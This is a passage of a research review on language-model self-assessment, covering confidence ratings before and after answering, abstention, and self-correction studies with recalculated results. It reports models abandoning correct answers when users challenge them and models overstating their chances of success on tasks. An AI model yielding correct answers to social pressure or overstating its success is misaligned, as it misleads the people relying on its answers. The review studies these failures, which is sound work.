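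Rating confidence before answering takes less compute than rating it afterwards, because the model doesn't have to write the answer first. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, reports that a rating given after an answer takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much compute as one given before. The saving shrinks if the model then answers anyway. If a rating takes 1 unit of compute and an answer takes 1.4, rating every question first and answering two thirds of them takes about 1.9 units per question, compared with 2.4 for answering them all and rating afterwards.

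Asking for a rating first saves nothing if the model solves the problem in order to rate it. Kale's prompt therefore includes the line "DO NOT solve the problem" and tells the model to think briefly about the number of steps and the possible ways to fail, then give a percentage. A stricter prompt in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) forbids any calculation or partial answer and asks for a gut feeling between 0 and 1, with a short reason. Reasoning models can still work out a whole answer in their hidden reasoning before giving the rating, so Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, set the reasoning budget to zero when they tested such models on short tasks.

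### What a draft adds

Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate the probability that their answer would be correct, once before answering and once after. The table gives the AUROC of each estimate.

| Model | Questions | Rated before | Rated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.66 | 0.70 |
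| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.09. The exception is Claude on mathematics, where ratings given before a draft were no better than chance and those given after it were good. Ratings from five smaller open models also improved after a draft, by 0.02 to 0.08 in all 15 combinations of model and question type. A draft therefore usually improves the ratings, but often only a little.

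Part of the reason may be that some of the evidence appears only as the model works. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-7B wrote solutions to mathematics problems and was then asked, at successive points in each solution, whether it could solve the problem. Its probability of "Yes" moved closer to 0 or 1 as it saw more of the solution. The test compared these probabilities with the model's own final yes or no, so it shows that the model became more certain, but not whether its judgement became more accurate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a multiple-choice study, the model's internal activity at the end of the question, before it had seen the options, did not predict its later confidence.

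A finished attempt can also mislead the model. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success either before the attempt, when it could read the existing code but not run it, or afterwards, when it could also see the proposed change. The AUROC was slightly higher for the estimates made beforehand for all three models: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

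In one case, the model first put its chance of success at 45%, because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible-looking change, but the change failed. Barkan and colleagues found something similar when they asked ten models for a new estimate after every action on 499 programming tasks. Only four models were significantly better at distinguishing tasks they had solved from tasks they had failed after submitting their work than they were after their first action, and all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. An attempt at such a task can take a quarter of an hour, so an early estimate is more useful than a late one if it discriminates about as well.

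### Reflecting on confidence, effort and ability

Those studies measured ratings, while Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether models make better decisions about abstaining when they rate themselves first. They suspected that confidence was the wrong thing to ask about, so they borrowed alternatives from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate their situations. In the main part of their study, 12 models answered questions from 38 tasks and then rated themselves on seven scales. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted errors better than confidence did. The best scale beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, although picking the best of seven after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage.

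The abstention experiment used six models: GPT-5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, and LLaMA 3.3 70B. The appendix gives results for nine hard tasks, with about 2,670 questions between them. They include factual questions, mathematics and science from Humanity's Last Exam, causal and moral reasoning, two multilingual tests, and questions about other people's beliefs and emotions. Each model faced six conditions:

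- It had to answer every question.
- It could answer or output ABSTAIN, with no instruction to reflect (the bare option).
- It first rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that it could solve the task.
- It first rated how much effort it would need.
- It first rated its ability to solve the task.
- It first gave all three ratings.

The model gave its rating and then its answer in the same reply. Every prompt that offered abstention also included the statement "Both solving and abstaining are valid responses". The most important comparison is with the prompt that only added the option to abstain. The table gives reliable accuracy in percent.

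| Condition | GPT | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Qwen | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to answer | 38.5 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
| Bare option | 44.8 | 32.2 | 44.4 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 27.4 |
| Confidence | 45.6 | 35.2 | 45.7 | 52.8 | 29.0 | 27.8 |
| Effort | 45.7 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 53.0 | 29.4 | 27.0 |
| Ability | 43.5 | 37.4 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| All three | 45.8 | 41.5 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 |

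Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that reflecting on these scales substantially improves reliable accuracy in all the models. Compared with offering the option to abstain alone, reflection substantially helped only Claude and perhaps DeepSeek. With all three ratings, GPT gained 7.3 points over forced answering, but the option to abstain alone accounted for 6.3 of those points. Gemini and Qwen gained less than a point from reflection, and LLaMA did slightly worse when it reflected on effort.

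Some of the largest figures are also doubtful. With all three ratings, the study reports an F1 of 0.579 for Claude's abstentions. In the best case, where every abstention prevented an error, that F1 would mean Claude abstained on 29.3% of questions and answered 70.7%. Claude answered 28.2% of all questions correctly, so its reliable accuracy could be at most 39.9%, below the reported 41.5%. The same calculation limits DeepSeek to about 47%, well below the reported 53.4%. LLaMA's accuracy and F1 for this condition are identical to Qwen's, which looks like a copying error.

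The published figures can be checked by averaging the results for individual tasks, weighted by the number of questions in each. The averages match the published figures for forced answering, the bare option, confidence and effort to within about half a point. For all three ratings together, the averages are about 37% for Claude, 48% for DeepSeek and 28% for LLaMA. For GPT after reflection on ability, the average is about 45%, so the apparent loss from 44.8% to 43.5% may not be real. Effort is therefore the best-supported gain, and for Claude it probably worked better than all three ratings together.

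### Where the gain came from

The same task results show how many questions each model answered. The last column below gives the F1 of a model that always abstains, which is high here because most answers would be wrong.

| Model | Coverage, bare option | Coverage, effort | F1, bare option | F1, effort | F1, always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 84% | 82% | 0.387 | 0.425 | 0.76 |
| Claude | 85% | 67% | 0.323 | 0.594 | 0.84 |
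| DeepSeek | 79% | 74% | 0.424 | 0.546 | 0.76 |
| Gemini | 98% | 98% | 0.037 | 0.070 | 0.64 |
| Qwen | 93% | 92% | 0.156 | 0.186 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA | 94% | 97% | 0.126 | 0.060 | 0.85 |

No model came near the F1 it would have scored by refusing every question, so a rise in F1 is weak evidence of better judgement. LLaMA's F1 halved because it abstained less often, on 5.8% of questions when it was only given the option to abstain and on 2.7% when it was also asked to reflect on effort. Claude's F1 nearly doubled as its abstention rate rose from 15% to 33%.

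Claude abstained on about 490 more questions than with the bare option and would have answered only about 26 of them correctly, so the extra abstentions were far from random. But about 330 of them were on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where it was right only 4% of the time anyway, and its accuracy on those it still answered did not improve. If its reliable accuracy on each task had stayed at the bare-option level, the change in the mix of answered questions alone would have raised its overall reliable accuracy to 38%, which accounts for about six of the seven points gained.

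Recognising a whole type of question as too hard is useful for a general chatbot. A system that handles only one kind of question would gain much less, and a fixed rule to refuse exam-level mathematics might work as well as self-assessment. The one clearer improvement was on 500 factual questions, where Claude's wrong answers fell from about 126 to 97 while its correct answers stayed at about 98. This suggests that Claude got better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't, though the result covers only one model on one task.

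Two details of the scoring also affect these figures. On the tasks where GPT never abstained, its accuracy is identical in every condition, which implies that the study scored the answers from the forced run throughout. It therefore measured which questions the models chose to answer, but not whether reflection changed their answers. Some of the "would-be errors" may also be refusals or badly formatted replies that the study scored as wrong answers. When forced to answer, Claude got only one of 43 two-way moral comparisons right, far fewer than expected from guessing.

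### Informative ratings, few abstentions

Gemini made errors on almost half the questions but abstained on only about 2% of them. Its ratings still helped predict which questions it would get right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this by sorting the questions from the most to the least promising rating, calculating accuracy on the top part of the list at each cutoff, and taking the area under the resulting curve. For Gemini, a random order would give an area of about 0.52 and a perfect one about 0.86. Sorting by its confidence ratings gave 0.663, and sorting by its effort ratings gave 0.719. For LLaMA, a random order would give 0.27, while its confidence ratings gave 0.385 and the average of its three ratings gave 0.503.

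Bhattacharyya and colleagues interpret this as a failure to turn self-assessment into behaviour. A very low threshold for answering would produce the same pattern. Nothing in the prompt made a wrong answer worse than an abstention, so a model could honestly rate itself 3 out of 10 and still reasonably attempt the task. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports the idea that ratings and decisions share a source. The model's confidence when it had to answer predicted which questions it would later decline, and adding a separate estimate of its correctness, derived from its internal activity, did not improve the prediction.

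Claude's effort ratings ordered the questions slightly less well than its confidence ratings (0.490 against 0.517), yet the effort prompt made it abstain more often and raised its reliable accuracy further. Asking about effort thus seems to have made Claude stricter without improving its ranking of the questions. Effort ratings were also less informative than confidence ratings for GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. Averaging all three ratings improved on confidence alone for every model except Claude. Part of that improvement may come from having fewer ties, since an average has more possible values than a single score from 1 to 10.

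### When a wrong answer costs a dollar

Barkan and colleagues first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately tested whether they could. To give the models a reason to abstain, the prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better, while the other two families showed no such trend.

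In a second experiment, the models received a sequence of nine contracts, each for one programming task. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model saw the results of its earlier contracts before each new decision. The researchers ran 512 such sequences and chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that always accepted or always declined would therefore have an expected profit of zero, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would have an expected profit of 50 cents per contract.

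With half the tasks solvable, the expected profit per contract in dollars is (d − f)/2, where d is the share of unsolvable tasks the model declines and f is the share of solvable ones it declines. Profit can therefore rise a lot even if the model gets no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, a model that tells them apart as well as the one in the 100-question example would earn about 4 cents per contract if it accepted 95% of contracts and about 19 cents if it accepted half.

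By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. These gains came mainly from accepting fewer offers. GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident, hardly changed how often it accepted, and earned roughly nothing. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even after failing on half of the tasks.

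For each model, Barkan and colleagues then looked for a confidence threshold that separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined, allowing the threshold to vary with the model's earnings so far. These thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions, so the models mostly acted on their stated estimates, and the poor results came from estimates that were too high. The test is lenient, however, because the researchers fitted the thresholds after the fact, and a model that accepts almost everything will fit a low threshold almost automatically. The estimate and the decision also came in the same reply, which makes them more likely to match. Even so, the result suggests that Gemini's low abstention rate in the other study may have been due more to the lack of a penalty than to an inability to use its own ratings.

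Newer models are still overconfident before they act. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. On a set of 100 tasks, the large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two models with 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points because the models' predictions fell by less than their performance.

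The accuracy of these predictions can vary widely between tasks. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded in one of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2, the larger model, predicted 96% and succeeded in 29. On another, both models predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Any threshold low enough to let GLM-5.2 attempt the second task would also have let Qwen3.5-9B attempt it.

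## Letting the model criticise and revise its answer first

A longer form of reflection adds two steps between the draft answer and the decision. The model writes a critique of its draft in ordinary sentences, then writes a new answer that takes the critique into account. The model, or a program, then decides whether the user sees that answer or "I don't know". In the coal coke example, the model might question where the figure of 28.0 came from. It might then change the figure to the correct 24.8, change it to another wrong number, or leave it alone. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside help, such as a search engine, a test run of its code or a hint that the draft is wrong.

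Revision can change both the answer and the decision to abstain. Effective reliability assigns 1 point to a correct answer, 0 to an abstention and −1 to a wrong answer, so correcting a wrong draft gains two points and abstaining on it gains one. But abstaining only requires the model to notice that something is wrong, whereas correcting the draft also requires it to find the right answer. Changing a correct draft to a wrong answer loses two points, and abstaining on it loses one.

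Many studies do not separate the effect of revising from the effect of abstaining. Some give the model no option to abstain and measure only changed answers, so they provide little evidence about whether the critique would have been a good basis for abstaining. Others have the model revise and abstain in one step, then report accuracy on the questions it still answers. That accuracy could rise because the answers improved or because the model withheld more of the wrong ones.

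### When revision raises accuracy

Let a be the accuracy of the drafts. The repair rate r is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes correct, and the corruption rate c is the share of correct drafts that it makes wrong. Without abstention, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − a·c.

Suppose a critique prompt leads a model to fix 20% of its wrong answers (the repair rate) and spoil 10% of its correct ones (the corruption rate). A weak model that gets 40 of 100 drafts right fixes 12 of its 60 errors and spoils 4 of its 40 correct answers, so its accuracy rises from 40% to 48%. A strong model that gets 90 right fixes 2 of its 10 errors and spoils 9 of its 90 correct answers, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. The strong model loses accuracy at the same rates because it starts with nine times as many correct answers as errors.

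Revision helps only if a is below r/(r + c), which is two thirds in the example. This condition has the same form as the one for abstain accuracy, with r in place of the catch rate and c in place of the false-alarm rate. If both rates stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would move every model's accuracy towards that value. The weak model would go from 40% to 48% to 54%, and the strong one from 90% to 83% to 78%. In practice the rates may change, because a model that has approved an answer once may well approve it again.

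The rates also differ between models, so weak models may not always gain. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), a study of factual errors, found that reflection led the smaller Llama 2-Chat models to replace correct answers with false ones. Reflection helped only at around 70 billion parameters, mainly on open-domain questions, and had slight effects in finance and science.

### The first claims and their correction

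Early work on revision aimed to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a loop for medical questions. The model first writes background knowledge about the question, and a scorer rates how factual it is. If the score is below a threshold, the program gives the model the score and asks it to refine the text. The model then writes an answer and revises it in a similar loop until it is consistent enough with the background. Finally, the program checks whether the answer addresses the question and, if it doesn't, restarts the whole process.

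Human raters compared the results with direct answers to questions about biomedical research. The share of sentences that contradicted the sources or lacked support in them fell from 8.7% to 7.4% for Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 8.1% to 6.3% for ChatGPT. Gains were larger on an automatic measure of agreement with the source material or reference answer, which runs from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (agreement). ChatGPT scored 0.59 when it answered directly, 0.52 when it wrote background first without refining, and 0.68 with the full loop, so the refinement seems to have produced the improvement.

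However, the loop uses separate programs to score consistency and relevance, so it is not pure self-reflection. One of these scorers was also an evaluation metric, so some gain on that metric was to be expected. The system could have abstained when an answer kept failing its checks, but Ji and colleagues did not test this.

Other early studies reported much larger gains, and *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed where some of them came from. The programs in those studies compared each draft with the answer key and stopped revising once it was correct. This sets the corruption rate to zero, so accuracy can't fall. With this help, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, repairing 57% of its errors in up to two rounds. But each question has five options, so a model that knew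 its answer was wrong and guessed among the rest, without repeating itself, would repair 50% in two rounds.

The gains disappeared when the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. The table shows accuracy in percent on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and CommonSenseQA.

| Model | Test | Draft | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
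| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA halved in the first round, so it must have changed at least half of its correct answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them. The wording also invited changes, since the prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which assumes there are problems. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man spends $75 on yogurt in 30 days, then wrote on review that it had made a mistake.

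More neutral wording lowered accuracy less. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify whether its answer was correct, its mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. With the same prompt, Llama-2 still lost 4 points on mathematics and 40 on CommonSenseQA. None of the wordings they tried raised either model's accuracy.

They also found a flaw in how earlier work had measured success. Self-Refine, a method that alternates critique and revision, had reportedly raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task that required a model to use 20 to 30 given concepts in a text. The original prompt had not clearly told the model to use all of them, but the critique prompt did. When the original prompt included this instruction, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after revision.

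### "Are you sure?"

A user can trigger reflection by questioning an answer, without asking for a critique. In the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), ten models answered classification questions and then had every answer challenged, whether or not it was right. Across seven tasks and five challenges, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. All ten models lost accuracy. GPT-4 lost 6.4 points, and Anthropic's early model Claude 1.3 lost 35.1.

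Every model was nonetheless more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, so a changed answer was some evidence of an error. The wording of the challenge mostly affected how often the models changed their answers. In the table, discrimination is the signal-detection measure from the first section, calculated here by treating a changed answer as a sign of error.

| Challenge | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Discrimination | Change in accuracy (points) |
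|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21% | 31% | 0.29 | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 25% | 36% | 0.33 | −8.1 |
| User claims a linguistics PhD and disagrees | 44% | 58% | 0.35 | −17.9 |
| User's teacher said the answer is wrong | 52% | 64% | 0.31 | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54% | 69% | 0.38 | −22.9 |

The discrimination values are rough because these figures pool very different models and tasks. But they hardly vary, while the models' rate of dropping correct answers more than doubles. Open disagreement seems to have moved the threshold for changing an answer without making the models much better at identifying which answers to change. Discrimination was also weak, about a third of the 0.97 in the 100-question example.

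The experiment also shows why a changed answer may be more useful as a reason to abstain than as a replacement. GPT-4 initially answered 88.4% of questions correctly, then changed 10.4% of its correct answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. Abstaining whenever it changed an answer would have raised reliable accuracy to about 91% at 87% coverage, whereas using the new answers lowered accuracy to about 82%. But abstaining would have withheld more correct answers than wrong ones, so abstain accuracy would have dropped from 0.88 to 0.83.

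### Newer models

Newer models do better, at least when they can check the answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers without suggesting that a user disagreed. The first task, SAT, asks for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. The second, BBEH, is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and the third is the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The rates below are calculated from the shares of all questions that went from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong.

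| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repair rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 1% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 47.8% | 27% | 23% |
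| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| HLE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| HLE | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| HLE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected most of their errors and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. Across the tasks in BBEH, revision also helped more on those that two judge models had rated as easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Factual questions usually give a model no comparable way to check its answer. For example, a question about the heating value of coal coke contains no constraint that a wrong number would violate.

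The BBEH rows show why revision no longer has to lower a strong model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro corrected its errors at about the same rate as the much weaker Flash Lite, but it changed only 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At Flash Lite's rate of 23%, its accuracy would have fallen by about 15 points instead of rising by one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose even though the models abandoned many of their correct drafts. Claude got 22 of 200 drafts right. When it revised, it changed 17 of those 22 to wrong answers and 22 wrong drafts to correct ones, which raised its accuracy from 11% to 13.5%. The final answer was correct 23% of the time after a correct draft and 12% of the time after a wrong one, so the draft had little effect on the result. Revision here looks more like a second guess than a correction. Neither the drafts nor the revised answers were accurate enough to show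 to a user, and the gain would be a poor reason to prefer revision to abstention.

The errors that remain in strong models may also be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. The DeepSeek model's repairs can add at most one percentage point to its accuracy, and corrupting just over 1% of its correct drafts would cancel that gain.

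In the same experiment, noticing an error and repairing it were largely separate abilities. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and repaired about a third as many. Claude detected only 10.1% but repaired 29.1%, so it must have repaired many errors it hadn't flagged. Telling the models where they had located the error lowered GPT-3.5's repair rate to 15.5% and Claude's to 12.8%. Judged only on repairs made without this information, GPT-3.5 is slightly worse than Claude, but its flags might be a far better basis for abstaining, depending on how many correct answers it also flagged.

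### Up to ten rounds on medical questions

A model that misses an error in one critique might find it in another. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) allowed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, up to ten rounds of reflection. The prompt tells the model to act as a critical reviewer of its previous reasoning. If the model finds no factual or logical flaw, it reports that it is satisfied and the process stops. Otherwise it writes new reasoning and a new answer, which it reviews in the next round.

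| Test | Questions | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exams | 1,273 | 87.8%, 88.8% | 74.8%, 76.0% |
| HeadQA, Spanish specialist exams | 244 | 91.4%, 90.6% | 79.1%, 79.1% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | 500 | 70.8%, 69.0% | 71.6%, 69.6% |

The largest of these changes amounts to about 15 questions. Accuracy usually settled after a few rounds rather than climbing steadily, although GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA kept fluctuating. One reason is that the reviewer rarely objected. On each test, GPT-4o accepted more than 85% of its drafts at the first review. It was wrong on 146 of the 500 PubMedQA questions but questioned fewer than 75 drafts, so it can have caught at most about half of its errors.

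For some questions, the model still has not accepted its answer by the tenth round, which is a natural signal to abstain. Zhan and colleagues instead took a majority vote over all the answers the model had given to such a question. Their results therefore show that repeated revision did not reliably improve accuracy, but not whether repeated failure to accept an answer identifies the questions on which the model should abstain.

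### Scoring the answer after revision

Ren and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects by measuring both accuracy and discrimination before and after revision. PaLM 2 criticised and rewrote each of its four sampled answers to each TruthfulQA question, and the program then applied the scoring schemes described earlier. In the revision prompt's worked example, the draft answer is that John Hinckley Jr. assassinated Ronald Reagan in 1981. The critique is that Reagan survived, and the new answer is that Hinckley shot and wounded him.

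When the model judged each answer separately, revision raised accuracy from 59.1% to 66.3%, but calibration-AUC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, fell from 73.8 to 70.6. That fall is small compared with the sampling error. Accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points and AUC fell by 0.5 to 5.7 under all eight scoring schemes, but these are not independent tests because they all score the same revised answers. A plausible explanation is that revision removed the errors the model could recognise most easily, leaving ones that looked more like correct answers.

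Revision was still worthwhile overall. The area under the curve of accuracy against abstention rate, which combines both effects, rose from 58.2 to 61.8. Under the bell-curve assumption, abstaining on the 30% of answers with the lowest scores would raise accuracy from 59% to about 70% without revision, and from 66% to about 75% with it. Abstaining therefore adds about 9 points after revision, instead of 11. A threshold chosen on unrevised drafts may not suit revised ones.

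### Critiques in related languages

A system can also use the critique only to decide whether to abstain, without revising the draft. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, did this for questions in languages that are rare in training data. The model first answers a question, for example in Bengali. The program then prompts it to "review the proposed answer and provide a paragraph of feedback on its correctness" in three related languages, such as Hindi, Telugu and Nepali. Given all three comments, the model labels its answer true or false, and the program abstains if the label is false. Since the draft stays the same, any change in the results comes from the decision alone.

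The program picks related languages by features such as grammar, sound system, ancestry and geography. The table gives GPT-4's abstain accuracy on a machine-translated version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The first results column is for a true/false verdict with no written feedback.

| Language of the question | No feedback | Feedback in the same language | Feedback in English | Feedback in related languages |
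|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.752 |
| Tamil | 0.585 | 0.548 | 0.541 | 0.659 |
| Nepali | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.703 | 0.730 |
| Malayalam | 0.528 | 0.567 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| Marathi | 0.597 | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.674 |
| Telugu | 0.519 | 0.589 | 0.550 | 0.636 |
| Kannada | 0.589 | 0.628 | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| Mean of these seven | 0.589 | 0.613 | 0.617 | 0.678 |
| Mean of eight well-resourced languages | 0.686 | 0.728 | 0.789 | 0.785 |

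Feedback in related languages matched or beat the alternatives in all seven low-resource languages. In well-resourced languages such as French and Chinese, feedback in English worked just as well. Comments in related languages contradicted each other more often, and the decisions were most accurate when the comments conflicted, which suggests that disagreement helped the model recognise a doubtful answer. The method was less impressive on Belebele, a reading test, where it had the best average in low-resource languages (0.639) but scored 0.791 in well-resourced ones, below the 0.814 of a method based on agreement between repeated answers.

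The results for Aya-13B, a smaller multilingual model, need more caution. Its abstain accuracy on MMLU in the seven low-resource languages was 0.337 with the plain verdict and 0.635 with related-language feedback. But its effective reliability with that feedback was −0.03, and subtracting this from the abstain accuracy gives a base error rate of about 0.66. Abstaining on every question would therefore have scored about 0.66, slightly more than related-language feedback, the best method. With the plain verdict, the model accepted nearly all of its drafts, so its score of 0.337 is close to the score for never abstaining.

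Judging by the published averages, Aya answered a similar share of the questions with each type of feedback: about 27% with related languages, 24% with randomly chosen languages and 31% with English. Its reliable accuracy was 0.447, 0.364 and 0.388 respectively. Feedback in related languages thus did help the model choose which questions to answer, although more than half of its answers were still wrong. The decisions also depended partly on chance. When Feng and colleagues generated the feedback three times for the same MMLU questions in six of the languages, the decision changed at least once for 16% to 29% of the questions.

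### Training the model to reflect and abstain

The prompts above rely on a model's existing ability to reflect. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write its reasoning, then a reflection on it, and then either an answer or "I don't know", all in one output. One reward depends on whether the reflection correctly judges the draft. Another governs abstention. The model produces 16 outputs for each training question, and the training rewards "I don't know" if none of them has the right answer and penalises it if at least one does.

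They tracked what happened to each draft answer that a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for 3,220 mathematics and common-sense questions. The results below exclude 19 drafts from which they could not extract an answer.

| Draft | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2,454) | 2,399 | 22 | 33 |
| Wrong (747) | 82 | 455 | 210 |

The trained model repairs 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and corrupts 22 of 2,454 correct ones (0.9%). At these rates, revision would raise accuracy for any model that gets fewer than about 92% of its drafts right. The repair rate is lower than most of those for the prompted models above, and the trained model's advantage comes from rarely spoiling a correct answer.

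These counts also show how much of the gain came from revision and how much from abstention. The drafts were 76.7% correct. If the model had revised its answers but shown its draft wherever it abstained, accuracy would have been 78.5%. With the abstentions, reliable accuracy was 83.9%. Revision therefore accounts for about 2 of the 7 points gained, and abstention for the other 5. The model abstained on 28% of its wrong drafts and only 1.3% of its correct ones.

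Another comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from the abstention reward. On GSM8K, a version trained without either reward had a reliable accuracy of 84.8%. Adding the reward for accurate reflections raised it to 85.2%, adding the abstention reward alone raised it to 90.2%, and adding both raised it to 90.6%. All four versions still wrote a reflection, so the comparison tests the effect of rewarding accurate reflections, not the effect of reflecting itself. Adding the reflection reward to the abstention reward did clearly improve the reflections, cutting the share of wrong drafts that the model endorsed from 20% to 11%.

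Better judgements did not always lead to better decisions. Across the four tests, the model endorsed between 9% and 15% of wrong drafts when reflecting on them, yet 61% of wrong drafts still ended in a wrong answer. In many cases, it must have expressed doubt and then answered wrongly. In one published example, the model solves x² − 4 = 0 and records only the answer 2. When reflecting, it correctly objects that there are two roots, but it still gives 2 as its final answer.

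Training the model to go through two or three cycles of reflection and correction lowered its reliable accuracy on GSM8K from 90.6% to 89.1% and 88.1%, respectively. Coverage also fell, from 93.8% to 90.3% and 88.4%, although false endorsements dropped from 11% to 8% and 6%. A stricter threshold alone would have lowered coverage but raised reliable accuracy, so the extra cycles must have worsened either the answers or the choice of which ones to withhold.

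Prompting alone was less effective on the same models. Self-Refine changed accuracy by less than one point in all eight combinations of two models and four tests, raising it in four and lowering it in four. Telling the Qwen model that it could say "I don't know" gave a reliable accuracy of 86.8% on GSM8K at a coverage of 90.9%, compared with 78.4% for Self-Refine, which answered every question. The trained model reached 90.6% at a coverage of 93.8%. For a developer who can't train the model, these results suggest that letting it abstain works better than asking it to revise its answer.

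## Turning a self-assessment into a decision

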